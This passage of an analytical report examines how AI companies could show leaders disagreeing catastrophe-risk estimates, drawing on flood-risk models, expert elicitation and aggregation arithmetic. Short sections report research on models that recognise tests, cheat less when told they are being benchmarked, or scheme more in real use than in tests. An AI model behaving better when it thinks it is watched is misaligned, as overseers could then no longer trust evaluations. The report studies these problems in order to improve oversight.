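The word also hides from the public how many senior people were on each side of the argument about the change, and which labels they preferred. If half wanted "very low" and half wanted "medium", "low" would be a compromise that nobody believed in, like the midpoint between two conflicting forecasts. If everyone was choosing between "very low" and "low", the disagreement was much smaller.

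The public knows about this argument only from Claude's review of the draft report. Claude had access to internal documents and chat channels, and the review took 24 minutes. It described one part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an incident that Claude considered informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, as Claude itself pointed out, but its review revealed a disagreement that the label would have hidden.

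Mowshowitz thought the risk was at least "low" and was inclined to call it "medium". He argued that "very low" was never consistent with Anthropic's own reasoning, because one of its eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one part. Anthropic could answer that "very low" described only accidental misalignment, the subject of most of its analysis. Leaders would need to know whether a label covered both kinds of misalignment or only the accidental kind.

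The August report also revised the February verdict on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had discovered that its filters against weapons misuse had not been running for eleven months on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors rated and tested its models. It found no clearly concerning misuse, but now rates the risk at the time as "low" instead of "very low". The first risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Showing leaders the full range of staff estimates in February would probably not have helped, because everyone who didn't know about the gap would have underestimated the risk.

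### What did the leaders themselves see?

All of this evidence comes from published documents, and executives may have seen much more. For Opus 4.6, the two decision-makers received the evaluation teams' report on the model's capabilities and a separate internal team's criticism of it. The system card doesn't reproduce either document. The documents may have listed all 16 survey answers or only included the sentence about "none of the participants". The published record shows how disagreement was reduced before it reached the public, but not how much of it the executives saw before they decided.

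At least some leaders must have known about the disagreement in August, because senior people were having it. But they may not have learned about it from a written report. Leaders who hear an argument in a meeting learn the views of the people present, who may not include junior evaluators.

There is much less public evidence about disagreement among evaluators at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The closest comes from METR's study of rogue deployments in early 2026, which covered both companies. METR wrote a private report for each participating company as well as the public one, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which reposts METR's announcements. The companies could redact their own information from the public report but had no other editorial control over it, and METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, they had redacted nothing else important to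 its conclusions. METR (2026) also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. So people at OpenAI and Google have received more detailed outside assessments than the public has, but it isn't known whether the companies' own evaluators agreed with those assessments or what the executives read.

This makes it hard to compare the companies fairly. METR could find the missing answer in Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic published the result and shared the details behind it. Another company might lose as much disagreement, or more, without outsiders being able to tell.

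## Where does the comparison with household flood decisions fail?

Much of the evidence that a single figure can mislead comes from floods and houses, but AI company executives are in a different position from home buyers. Some differences make a range of estimates more useful to executives than to households, while others make it less useful or even risky. Most of these differences are well documented, but how they would affect executives' use of a range is inferred.

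### Checking estimates against what happened

Flood models make predictions about millions of houses, and some of those houses flood every year, so the predictions can be checked against actual losses. In *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*, Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026) compared the three models behind federal flood-insurance pricing with the program's claims since 1978. The models' average estimate of yearly losses was $1.80 per $1,000 of coverage, and the claims came to $1.74 after adjustments for inflation and the number of policies. But First Street's estimates were roughly twice other modelers', and one company's figure for Florida was about a thirteenth of its competitors'.

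Such checks have limits. The close match depends on the period, because claims since 2000 average $2.37. Porter of First Street told Smart Cities Dive that only about 40 years of claims wouldn't closely match any model's 100-year flood zone. A house with a 1 percent annual chance of flooding has only a 33 percent chance of flooding at least once in 40 years (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Claims can therefore show that a modeler is wrong on average, but they are little help in judging the estimate for one house. Modelers also publish few of these checks, so most home buyers never see one.

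People estimating the risk of AI catastrophe have far less evidence than households estimating flood risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. Waiting for data on rare disasters wouldn't help much. The middle half of the forecasts of a human-caused epidemic in a single year ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. If those chances held for ten years, even the higher figure would imply about a 90 percent chance of no epidemic, so ten years without one would favor the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1.

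This makes it more useful to show leaders the range of estimates. Insurance claims may eventually show which flood modeler deserves more trust, but evaluators have no similar basis for rejecting a colleague's estimate of catastrophe. For the same reason, nobody can check whether the range is wide enough. Evaluators can test some steps in the argument, such as how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, but forecasters who predicted those results well still disagreed about epidemics.

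### Questioning the authors

A home buyer gets a finished flood-risk score, whereas AI executives can ask an evaluator why two estimates differ and order another test. Cooper and colleagues found no flood-risk product that its providers and users had developed together, although the public can comment on and protest changes to FEMA's maps. Ziosi and colleagues write that AI developers already use evaluation results to decide whether to delay a release or investigate further.

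Executives should therefore be able to do more with a range of estimates than home buyers can, because an executive can find out why the estimates conflict. A buyer who sees two conflicting scores can do little except pick one or average them.

But this advantage depends on having time to ask. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Executives who first see the range just before a planned release may be nearly as stuck as the home buyer.

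### Who bears the harm

An owner who underestimates a flood risk puts their own house in danger. An AI company receives the revenue from a release, but many of the potential harms fall on third parties. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may therefore have too little incentive to reduce those harms.

This difference can make a range of estimates irrelevant to a company that considers only its own interests. Suppose a release would earn the company $1 billion and benefit nobody else, a catastrophe would cost the world $500 billion, and evaluators estimate the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 to 1 percent. The expected harm is between $0.5 billion and $5 billion, so whether the release is worthwhile for the world depends on which estimate is right. If the company would bear only a tenth of the cost, its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, so it would still expect to profit at every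 estimate in the range.

Executives who do care about outsiders would find the range useful, but they would also have a reason to favor its lower end, and people tend to favor the part of a range that contains an answer they like. Whether AI executives do this is unknown. They also have reasons for caution, since a catastrophe could ruin the company and might harm them personally.

People who bear the loss themselves don't necessarily pay attention to disagreement, either. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found that from 2015 to 2024, people tended to move toward neighborhoods where the two modelers disagreed more about wind and wildfire risk. That is only a correlation, and people move for many reasons, but it is a reason not to assume that households are more prudent than labs.

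Still, the split between who gains and who loses is probably the best reason not to give leaders a range alone and let them interpret it as they like. In aviation, regulators, not companies, set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to add a safety margin for flaws in their tests, later gains in a model's abilities and safeguards that fail. Under a rule like that, greater uncertainty requires more caution, whichever value in the range executives prefer. Ziosi and colleagues write that developers often omit the margin.

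### When estimators depend on each other

CoreLogic and First Street are separate organizations, and neither works for the home buyer. But their estimates aren't fully independent, because both draw on data from the same international climate assessment. Their national averages nearly match, but this may not mean both are right. In Dusseau and colleagues' comparison, First Street's figures were about double those of several other modelers, though that study used older estimates and a different set of homes.

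At an AI company, many of the estimators work for the people who will decide. Outside assessors can depend on the company too. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Evaluators may also work from the same test data and hear each other's opinions before giving their own. One can only guess how much lab staff influence one another, but the effect of shared errors is easy to calculate.

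Suppose ten evaluators are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of about 1.8 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The estimates also look more consistent than they should, because the shared part of the error moves all ten in the same direction. Their spread is about 71 percent of what it would be if the errors were independent (√(1 − 0.5)).

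Evaluators at the same company share data and an employer, so a narrow range of estimates from them is weak evidence that they know the answer, and showing it could give leaders false comfort. A wide range deserves more attention because the evaluators disagreed despite what they share.

### Models that recognize tests

Modeling a river doesn't change how the river behaves, but testing an AI model can change what it does, because these models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs that the model recognized a test in about 26 percent of problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations.

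Awareness of being tested seems to shape the choices of Anthropic's newer models more often. In its automated audits, the company flagged this in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

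A model that recognizes a test can look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a blog post by peralice, tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. This was a quick test on one artificial task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

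The error can also go the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's tests of agent safety than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test did not significantly change its results, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect explanations moved the results in opposite directions.

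Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that averaging more runs can't rule out this kind of error, because two models can have identical average scores and still differ completely in how their behavior changes between tests and real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests but 25 percent of real cases. With 1,000 test runs, the 95 percent interval around the test result would be about 3.6 to 6.4 percent, which is narrow but far below the real rate.

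A range that evaluators calculate from test scores is therefore less useful than it looks. Showing leaders the spread of evaluators' judgments could help more, because some evaluators may trust the tests much less than others do, which the scores don't show.

### Estimates that go out of date

Flood risk usually changes slowly enough for an estimate to stay useful for years. According to Cooper and colleagues, the federal flood-insurance program hardly changed its system for rating properties between 1968 and its recent overhaul. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Even an unchanged model can become more capable after testing if users give it better tools or more computing power than the evaluators did.

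An old range is therefore likely to be too low, at least for what a model can do. Leaders who see it without a date or a description of the evaluators' tools may find it more reassuring than they should. Rapid progress also leaves less time to settle disagreements. The length of tasks the best models can complete may double between two of Anthropic's risk reports. Leaders will often have to decide while the estimates still conflict, which is a reason to show them the conflict.

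### Decisions leaders can and can't reverse

An owner normally raises a house only once, so it is important to get the height right the first time. AI companies can often proceed in stages, by releasing a model to a limited group or keeping it on their own servers, which leaves them more options if something goes wrong. Ziosi and colleagues also mention halting a release or recalling a model.

Disagreement can be a reason to release a model in stages. Suppose a full release would bring benefits worth 10, and leaders find two teams equally believable, one expecting no harm and the other expecting harm worth 30. Releasing to everyone at once has an average result of −5. Now suppose the company first releases the model at a tenth of the scale and learns which team is right. It stops at −2 (1 − 3) if the model is harmful, and otherwise continues to a full release and gets 10. The average result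 is 4.

If both teams had instead estimated the harm at 15, leaders would learn nothing from a small release and shouldn't release the model at all. A report that gave only the average would show 15 whether the teams agreed or not.

This reasoning works for harms that appear early and grow with the number of users, but catastrophes may do neither. One person in a small trial group could be enough to carry out an attack, and a few weeks without incident provide little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

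A company can't undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can copy the model and run it elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that risks then spread irreversibly and that people can remove the safeguards fairly easily. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes every precaution before release more important.

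Models with public weights can be nearly as capable as the best private ones. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best private model on a test of practical biology knowledge. If leaders are too optimistic about such a model, they can't correct the mistake after releasing its weights. They probably have a greater need to see the highest estimates, and the reasons for them, before such a release than before a limited trial.

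### What carries over from floods

Two findings about floods don't depend on who reads the estimates. A precise figure can hide a conflict between its sources, and sources can agree on the average while disagreeing about individual cases.

Schubert, Mach and Sanders, in *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, compared First Street's data for Los Angeles County with a more detailed local model. First Street estimated that 495,000 people were at risk from a 100-year flood and the local model estimated 425,000, a difference of 14 percent. But the two models agreed on only 24 percent of the land that at least one of them predicted would flood. Their estimates of the number of people at risk in individual cities typically differed about fourfold.

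The problem extends beyond one pair of models. Carrier Management (2025) describes a comparison in which 13 climate-risk companies rated the same 100 properties, and some found a serious flood risk where others found none. The organizers deliberately gave incomplete locations for 20 of the properties, and one model placed a well-known Boston store in Atlanta. Some conflicts come from mistakes like this, which people might find by asking why the ratings differ but would miss if they only saw an average.

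Doctors face the same problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) cites a comparison of two models that predicted patients' chances of dying. The models' average predictions differed by only 1 percentage point, but for a fifth of the patients their predictions were more than 20 points apart.

At an AI company, the individual cases might be different routes to catastrophe. Suppose one evaluation team puts the yearly chance of a biological disaster at 0.5 percent and of a cyber disaster at 0.1 percent, and another team reverses the figures. Both would report a total of about 0.6 percent. Leaders who saw only the total would think the teams agreed, although one team would direct most of the safeguards at biological risks and the other at cyber risks.

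## How can disagreeing estimates be combined and shown?

Leaders who see every estimate still have to make one decision, so they need a way to combine the estimates. Several methods are reasonable, and they can lead to opposite decisions.

### Five evaluators and one release

Suppose five evaluators estimate the chance that releasing a model would lead to a catastrophe at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 percent. Releasing the model would bring a gain of 20 units, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and holding the model back would bring neither. Release breaks even at a 2 percent chance of catastrophe (20 ÷ 1,000).

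| Average | Calculation | Result | Expected value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle answer | 1% | +10 |
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of (0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 5 × 20) | about 1.4% | about +6 |
| Mean | (0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 5 + 20) ÷ 5 | about 5.3% | about −33 |

A leader who uses the median or the geometric mean would release the model, and one who uses the mean would hold it back.

If leaders trust all five evaluators equally, they should use the mean. If there were 1,000 releases like this one and each evaluator's estimate were correct for a different 200 of them, the expected numbers of catastrophes in the five groups would be 0.2, 1, 2, 10 and 40, or about 53 in total. The releases would gain 20,000 units and lose about 53,000. The median ignores how high the highest estimates are, although three-quarters of the expected catastrophes come from the group in which the most worried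 evaluator is right.

Anyone who defends the median because they think extreme estimates are usually mistakes does not trust the five evaluators equally. They may be right about extreme estimates, but they should say how much less they trust the evaluator who said 20 percent.

### What is it worth to find out who is right?

Suppose leaders could learn for certain which evaluator was right. They would release the model if the correct estimate was 0.1, 0.5 or 1 percent, for an expected gain of 19, 15 or 10 units, and hold it if the correct estimate was 5 or 20 percent. Without this knowledge they would hold the model and gain nothing. Averaged over the five estimates, the knowledge is worth 8.8 units ((19 + 15 + 10 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5), so further testing is worth at most that much.

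If all five evaluators were instead sure that the chance was 5.3 percent, leaders would also hold, but they would gain nothing from finding out who was right.

A test can be useful without identifying the right evaluator. A test that showed only whether the correct estimate was among the three low ones or the two high ones would be worth the full 8.8 units, because it would lead to the same decisions as identifying the evaluator. A test that could only confirm or rule out the 20 percent estimate would be worth 2.8 units. It would rule that estimate out four times out of five. The mean of the other estimates would then be 1.65 percent, and releasing the model would be worth 3.5 units.

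Real tests make mistakes, and even a fairly low error rate can make a test worthless. Suppose a test for telling the low estimates from the high ones is wrong 20 percent of the time. It would correctly clear the model in 48 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.8), with an average gain of about 15 units, and wrongly clear it in 8 percent (0.4 × 0.2), with an average loss of 105. The expected loss is larger than the expected gain, so leaders should hold the model even after a reassuring result, which makes the test pointless. A test that was right 90 percent of the time would be worth about 3.7 units.

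### Shared evidence and unequal credibility

The plain mean weights every evaluator equally, which overcounts evidence that several of them share. If the three lowest estimates all come from the same trial and leaders count them as one estimate of about 0.5 percent, the remaining estimates are 0.5, 5 and 20 percent. The median then rises from 1 to 5 percent, the geometric mean to about 3.7 percent and the mean to about 8.5 percent, so leaders would hold the model whichever average they used. If the two highest estimates shared a source instead, counting them once would lower the mean to 3.5 percent, still above the break-even point.

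Differences in credibility matter even more here. Without the 20 percent estimate, the mean is 1.65 percent and leaders should release the model. But they should withhold it if they give the evaluator who made that estimate more than about a 2 percent chance of being right and trust the other four equally. Executives may find it easier to debate how likely that evaluator is to be right than which average to use.

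Averaging can also understate the risk when evaluators have independent evidence. Suppose two evaluators both start from a 1 percent chance, and each finds a reason to multiply the odds by five. Each reports about 4.8 percent, so the average is also 4.8 percent. That is correct if they found the same reason, but if their reasons are independent, the odds should rise 25-fold, to a chance of about 20 percent.

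Forecasting researchers correct for this by "extremizing", or moving the average further from the starting point. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), this generally improves average forecasts, but teams of superforecasters often need little or none of it. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains that close collaborators need only a small correction because they already share most of their information, while forecasts from very different sources need a large one.

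Evaluators at one company are probably more like close collaborators. The correction also needs an agreed starting point, and there is no historical rate of AI catastrophes to use as one. Asking each evaluator what evidence they used seems more practical than applying a formula.

### The average or the worst case?

Some leaders will object that nobody knows enough to weight the five estimates, even equally, and that a company should guard against the worst plausible one. In the choice between releasing and holding, this approach leads to the same decision as using the mean. The two can conflict when there is a third option, such as adding safeguards that cost 8 units and prevent 90 percent of catastrophes.

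| Option | Value if 0.1% is right | If 1% is right | If 5% is right | If 20% is right | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 19 | 10 | −30 | −180 | −33.2 |
| Release with safeguards | 11.9 | 11 | 7 | −8 | 6.7 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing with safeguards has the best average result. A leader who guards against the worst estimate would still hold the model, because even with safeguards a release loses 8 units if the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. But if the safeguards prevented 95 percent of catastrophes, releasing with them would be worthwhile at every estimate, so both approaches would favor it. Even the weaker safeguards reduce the value of learning which estimate is right from 8.8 units to 3.7.

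The main problem with a worst-case rule is that one evaluator can determine the decision. If 19 evaluators say 0.1 percent and one says 3 percent, the mean is about 0.25 percent and a release is worth about 17.5 units, but leaders who followed the rule would hold the release. Someone also has to decide which estimates are plausible, and that person could include or exclude estimates to get the result they want.

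The best rule may depend on the decision. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough for choosing among safeguards. For example, two risk models could give very different figures for yearly damage but rank the safeguards in the same order. Leaders who only need the ranking could then act on it.

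Workshop participants also warned that many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. If so, even the mean may be too low. For a step a company can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, it seems sensible to let one well-argued high estimate trigger a further review, though letting it block every release would be harder to justify.

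### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Reputation is a poor way for leaders to decide which evaluators to trust more. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a review of six expert panels in which experts' ratings of each other matched experience and publication records but not accuracy.

Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, tests the experts instead. Each expert answers the questions decision-makers care about, along with calibration questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the calibration questions, or will learn them during the study, but the experts don't. For every question, experts give a median and a range that they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

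An expert whose ranges are accurate should miss about one true value in ten. Such an expert has a 7 percent chance of missing three or more out of ten through bad luck, and about a 0.2 percent chance of missing five or more. The method scores each expert's accuracy using probabilities like these, calculated from where the true values fall. It then multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges to get the expert's weight. Accuracy scores vary far more than the scores for narrowness, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. Experts below a cutoff get no weight.

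Most experts do badly on these tests. Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts across 33 studies had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual cutoff for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. In one of the studies, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species cause in the Great Lakes, and the method gave weight to only two of them. Weighting all nine equally produced similar median estimates, but the ranges were 34 percent wider on average.

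The weighted combination in that study scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the equally weighted one. But the researchers scored both on the same 13 questions they had used to set the weights, which favors the weighted version. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weighting did better in 32 of the 33 studies when scored this way, and that a true test on new outcomes is rarely possible. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, writes that performance weighting also does better on questions not used to set the weights.

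A company could get much of the benefit without weighting experts by performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared several ways of combining answers from 530 experts. Weighting the experts' full distributions by performance and taking the median improved forecasts by 65 percent over combining their medians. Doing the same with equal weights improved them by 46 percent. So about 70 percent of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were and using their answers.

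Averaging single guesses works badly because some guesses are wildly wrong. Suppose one expert's median for the number of attackers is 10 and another's is 1,000. The average is 505, about half the larger guess. If both experts give ranges that are equally wide in proportion to their medians, the median of their combined distribution is about 100. Cooke (2026) warns in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that errors in such guesses are so extreme that the average may not settle on a stable value as more guesses are added. But leaders who want the expected damage still need the mean of the combined distribution, because the median can be low even when there is a small chance of enormous harm.

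Agreement among experts is also a poor substitute for testing them. In 40 panels with at least ten experts each, Cooke found that agreement didn't predict how well a panel would do. Experts whose ranges tended to be right or wrong along with everyone else's were more likely than those who differed to be accurate when the panel was accurate overall, but less likely when it was inaccurate.

Cooke's method would be hard to use for AI catastrophes. Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and good calibration questions have to be close to the real subject. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people, and experts' scores on them don't predict how well they will do in their own field. A company could ask evaluators to predict the results of unpublished trials or the next model's test scores.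 But the forecasters who best predicted a laboratory trial still disagreed more than 70-fold about the risk of an epidemic. Colson and Cooke also note that there may be no predictive expertise to find where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, which could well apply to how many people will attempt an attack.

A company could reasonably use the method for measurable steps, such as how much a model helps novices. Ten calibration questions can show that someone's 90 percent ranges are too narrow, but not whether that person can tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 1 percent chance.

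### Discussion between two rounds of estimates

Evaluators can also improve their estimates by talking to each other, as long as they write down their own views first. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") follows this order. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how it works for AI risk. Each expert studies the risk model alone, then gives a first estimate for each part of it, with written reasons. The organizers focus the discussion on the parts where the experts disagree most. The experts then give new estimates, and the organizers combine them.

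After the first round, the organizers summarize the group's answers with the median, to limit the influence of outliers. In the example, the evaluator who said 20 percent would hear that the group's median was 1 percent, and might lower their estimate to fit in. If they lowered it to 5 percent, the group's mean would drop from 5.3 to 2.3 percent. A company should therefore keep the estimates from both rounds and ask anyone whose estimate changed a lot why they changed it. If they had a good reason, such as having misread the question, the second estimate would be more useful.

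Discussion won't settle every disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, which also has several rounds. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The study suggests trying adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together. They agree beforehand on what each result would mean, so the losing side can't easily explain away the result.

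### Separating likelihood from confidence

A pooled estimate of 5.3 percent doesn't show how good the evidence is. Under US intelligence standards, analysts should use separate sentences to state how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) makes a similar distinction. It rates its confidence by how much good evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees, and gives a likelihood when it can put a probability on the outcome.

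AI companies could copy this distinction, but the official likelihood terms would work badly for them. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent in US intelligence and up to 10 percent in an IPCC report. In the example, the IPCC's term would cover both 0.1 percent, at which leaders should release the model, and 5 percent, at which they should hold it. The lowest category in US intelligence runs from 1 to 5 percent, so it also includes the break-even point. Evaluators of rare catastrophes need numbers, or at least much narrower categories.

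There is some support for reporting both likelihood and confidence. Experienced officials notice statements about confidence and treat them differently from probabilities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk researchers broadly prefer to give a probability along with a judgment of how strong the underlying knowledge is. The paper proposes an "AI Risk Report Card" for these assessments, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps. It also suggests comparing probabilities with familiar events. For example, a 0.1 percent chance is about the same as the chance of getting ten heads in a row, and 20 percent is slightly less than the chance of getting two.

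Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment can still rest on weak knowledge, because good methods can't make up for missing data. Leaders who treat "low confidence" as criticism would discourage evaluators from reporting it. The label would also help leaders more if evaluators explained it, for example by writing "low confidence, because the estimates differ 200-fold and a trial next month could settle part of the dispute."

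### Recording dissent

Evaluators who disagree with a report's conclusion could add their own estimate, their reasons and what evidence would change their mind. Breaking each estimate into steps would help. Suppose the evaluators who said 1 and 20 percent both think there is a 50 percent chance that someone will use the model to attempt an attack. One thinks the attempt would have a 2 percent chance of success, and the other thinks 40 percent. They disagree only about the chance of success, and the company may be able to test part of that step. Murray and colleagues said they published their detailed cyber estimates so that experts could similarly find exactly where they disagreed.

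Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest questions for reviewers who suspect that a safety argument is too tidy. These include whether dissenting experts' views are represented in the report or have been "smoothed away", and whether doubts stated in one section are reflected in the overall conclusion. Asking these questions about Anthropic's February report might have drawn attention to the five survey answers that disappeared from its summary.

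We don't know how well recorded dissent works in AI companies. Some evaluators might exaggerate a risk to avoid blame later, and others might keep quiet if executives could see who had objected. A company could encourage the quiet ones to speak by hiding names at first, but leaders would then find it harder to ask questions.

### Choosing the rule before seeing the estimates

After seeing the numbers, a leader who wants to release the model in the example can choose the median, while one who wants to hold it back can choose the mean, and either choice looks technical. Leaders can prevent this by deciding beforehand which average to use, how to weight the evaluators, and what to do above and below the break-even point.

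In conventional risk management, Ziosi and colleagues explain, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later compares the results with them. AI companies' capability thresholds are partly an attempt to do the same, but the companies rarely specify what to do when evaluators disagree about whether a model has crossed one. The European Union's code of practice lets companies express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, but Ziosi and colleagues found no specific guidance on how to do this in a way that is useful for decisions and represents uncertainty faithfully.

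A fixed rule can turn out to be bad, and companies can rewrite their rules, as Anthropic has done with its thresholds. Leaders should be able to depart from a rule, but the company could require them to give the board a written reason first. For instance, an executive who wanted to ignore the 20 percent estimate would have to explain why the evaluator who gave it had less than a 2 percent chance of being right.

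### Testing what the decision-maker understands

A good report doesn't help a leader who misunderstands it. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they understand a safety argument before they act on it. They should be able to trace its reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change with different evidence, challenge it and revise it. In the example, someone could ask an executive what they would decide if the most worried evaluator withdrew their estimate. An executive who understood the report would say they would release the model, because the mean would fall to 1.65 percent.

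The decision-maker would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. An executive may not need to know how a test works if they have good reason to trust the people who ran it. But if the decision depends on something they don't understand, they should learn more, explain whose judgment they are relying on and why, or refuse to decide.

Four people tried the method over 12 weeks by playing roles at an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and evidence first. Writing the statements also made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a safety argument they had worked on. The team designed tests for decision-makers but didn't try them on anyone. It also didn't settle who should judge the answers, which could be awkward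 when the chief executive is taking the test.

### Would more detail overload leaders or give them an excuse?

Busy leaders can probably absorb a spread of estimates, although President Obama complained that conflicting probabilities about bin Laden left him more confused. Anthropic's risk reports are already long, so five estimates on one page would add little reading. People choosing when to catch a bus also did better when shown 50 dots representing possible arrival times than when shown a single time.

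Evaluators can also leave out detail that couldn't affect the decision. Colson and Cooke cite advice that quantifying uncertainty may not be worthwhile if it has little effect on the outcome. If the five estimates ran from 0.01 to 1 percent, every evaluator would favor releasing the model, and one sentence about the 100-fold disagreement might be enough. A disagreement between 1.5 and 3 percent would deserve more space because the break-even point lies between them.

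The worry that leaders will pick the number they like is harder to answer. People tend to favor the part of a range that suits them, and a bare range of 0.1 to 20 percent would make this easy for executives. Choosing the rule beforehand should help, and so should showing the pooled estimate along with how much weight the highest figure would need to change the decision. Neither step would stop a determined executive, but both would make the choice more visible to the board.

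Leaders might also use disagreement as a reason to delay. In one group of military officers, those who saw probabilities as numbers were more willing to wait for more information than those who saw words. Waiting is sometimes right, and leaders can work out when by including the effect of delay in the test's value. In the example, if each week of delay reduced the gain from releasing the model by 1 unit, a perfect test that took ten weeks would be worth only 2.8 units instead of 8.8. Evaluators who recommend more testing should say how long it would take, how accurate it would be and which result would change the decision, because leaders have no reason to wait for a test that couldn't change it.

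### A one-page report

The table sketches a report on the example, in which leaders can only release the model or hold it. The last column shows how much evidence supports each part.

| Part of the page | What it would contain | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and rule | Release or hold by a set date; hold if the mean is above 2% | Untested with AI leaders |
| All five estimates | Five marks on a line, with the break-even point at 2% | Partly tested: showing individual values helped bus riders and, to some extent, climate negotiators |
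| Pooled estimate | 5.3%, the mean with equal weights | Partly tested: equal weighting of full distributions did well on quantities with known answers, but not on catastrophes |
| Sources | What each evaluator relied on, and any overlap | Little evidence: students ignored a brief label saying whether experts had used the same model |
| Confidence | Low, because the estimates differ 200-fold | Partly tested: officials notice such statements, but may not decide better |
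| Dissent | The reasons for the highest and lowest estimates, in the evaluators' own words | Untested |
| What could change the decision | Giving the 20% estimate less than 2% of the weight, or a test that takes a stated time and is accurate enough | The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has tested whether leaders use it well |
| Check on understanding | "What would you decide without the 20% estimate?" | Proposed by Barrett and colleagues, but untested |

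The parts might also work less well together than separately. For example, a leader who sees "5.3%" in large type may never look at the five marks. Evaluators could put the marks first and print the pooled estimate on the same line. Leaders would then see that none of the five evaluators gave that figure and only one gave a higher one.
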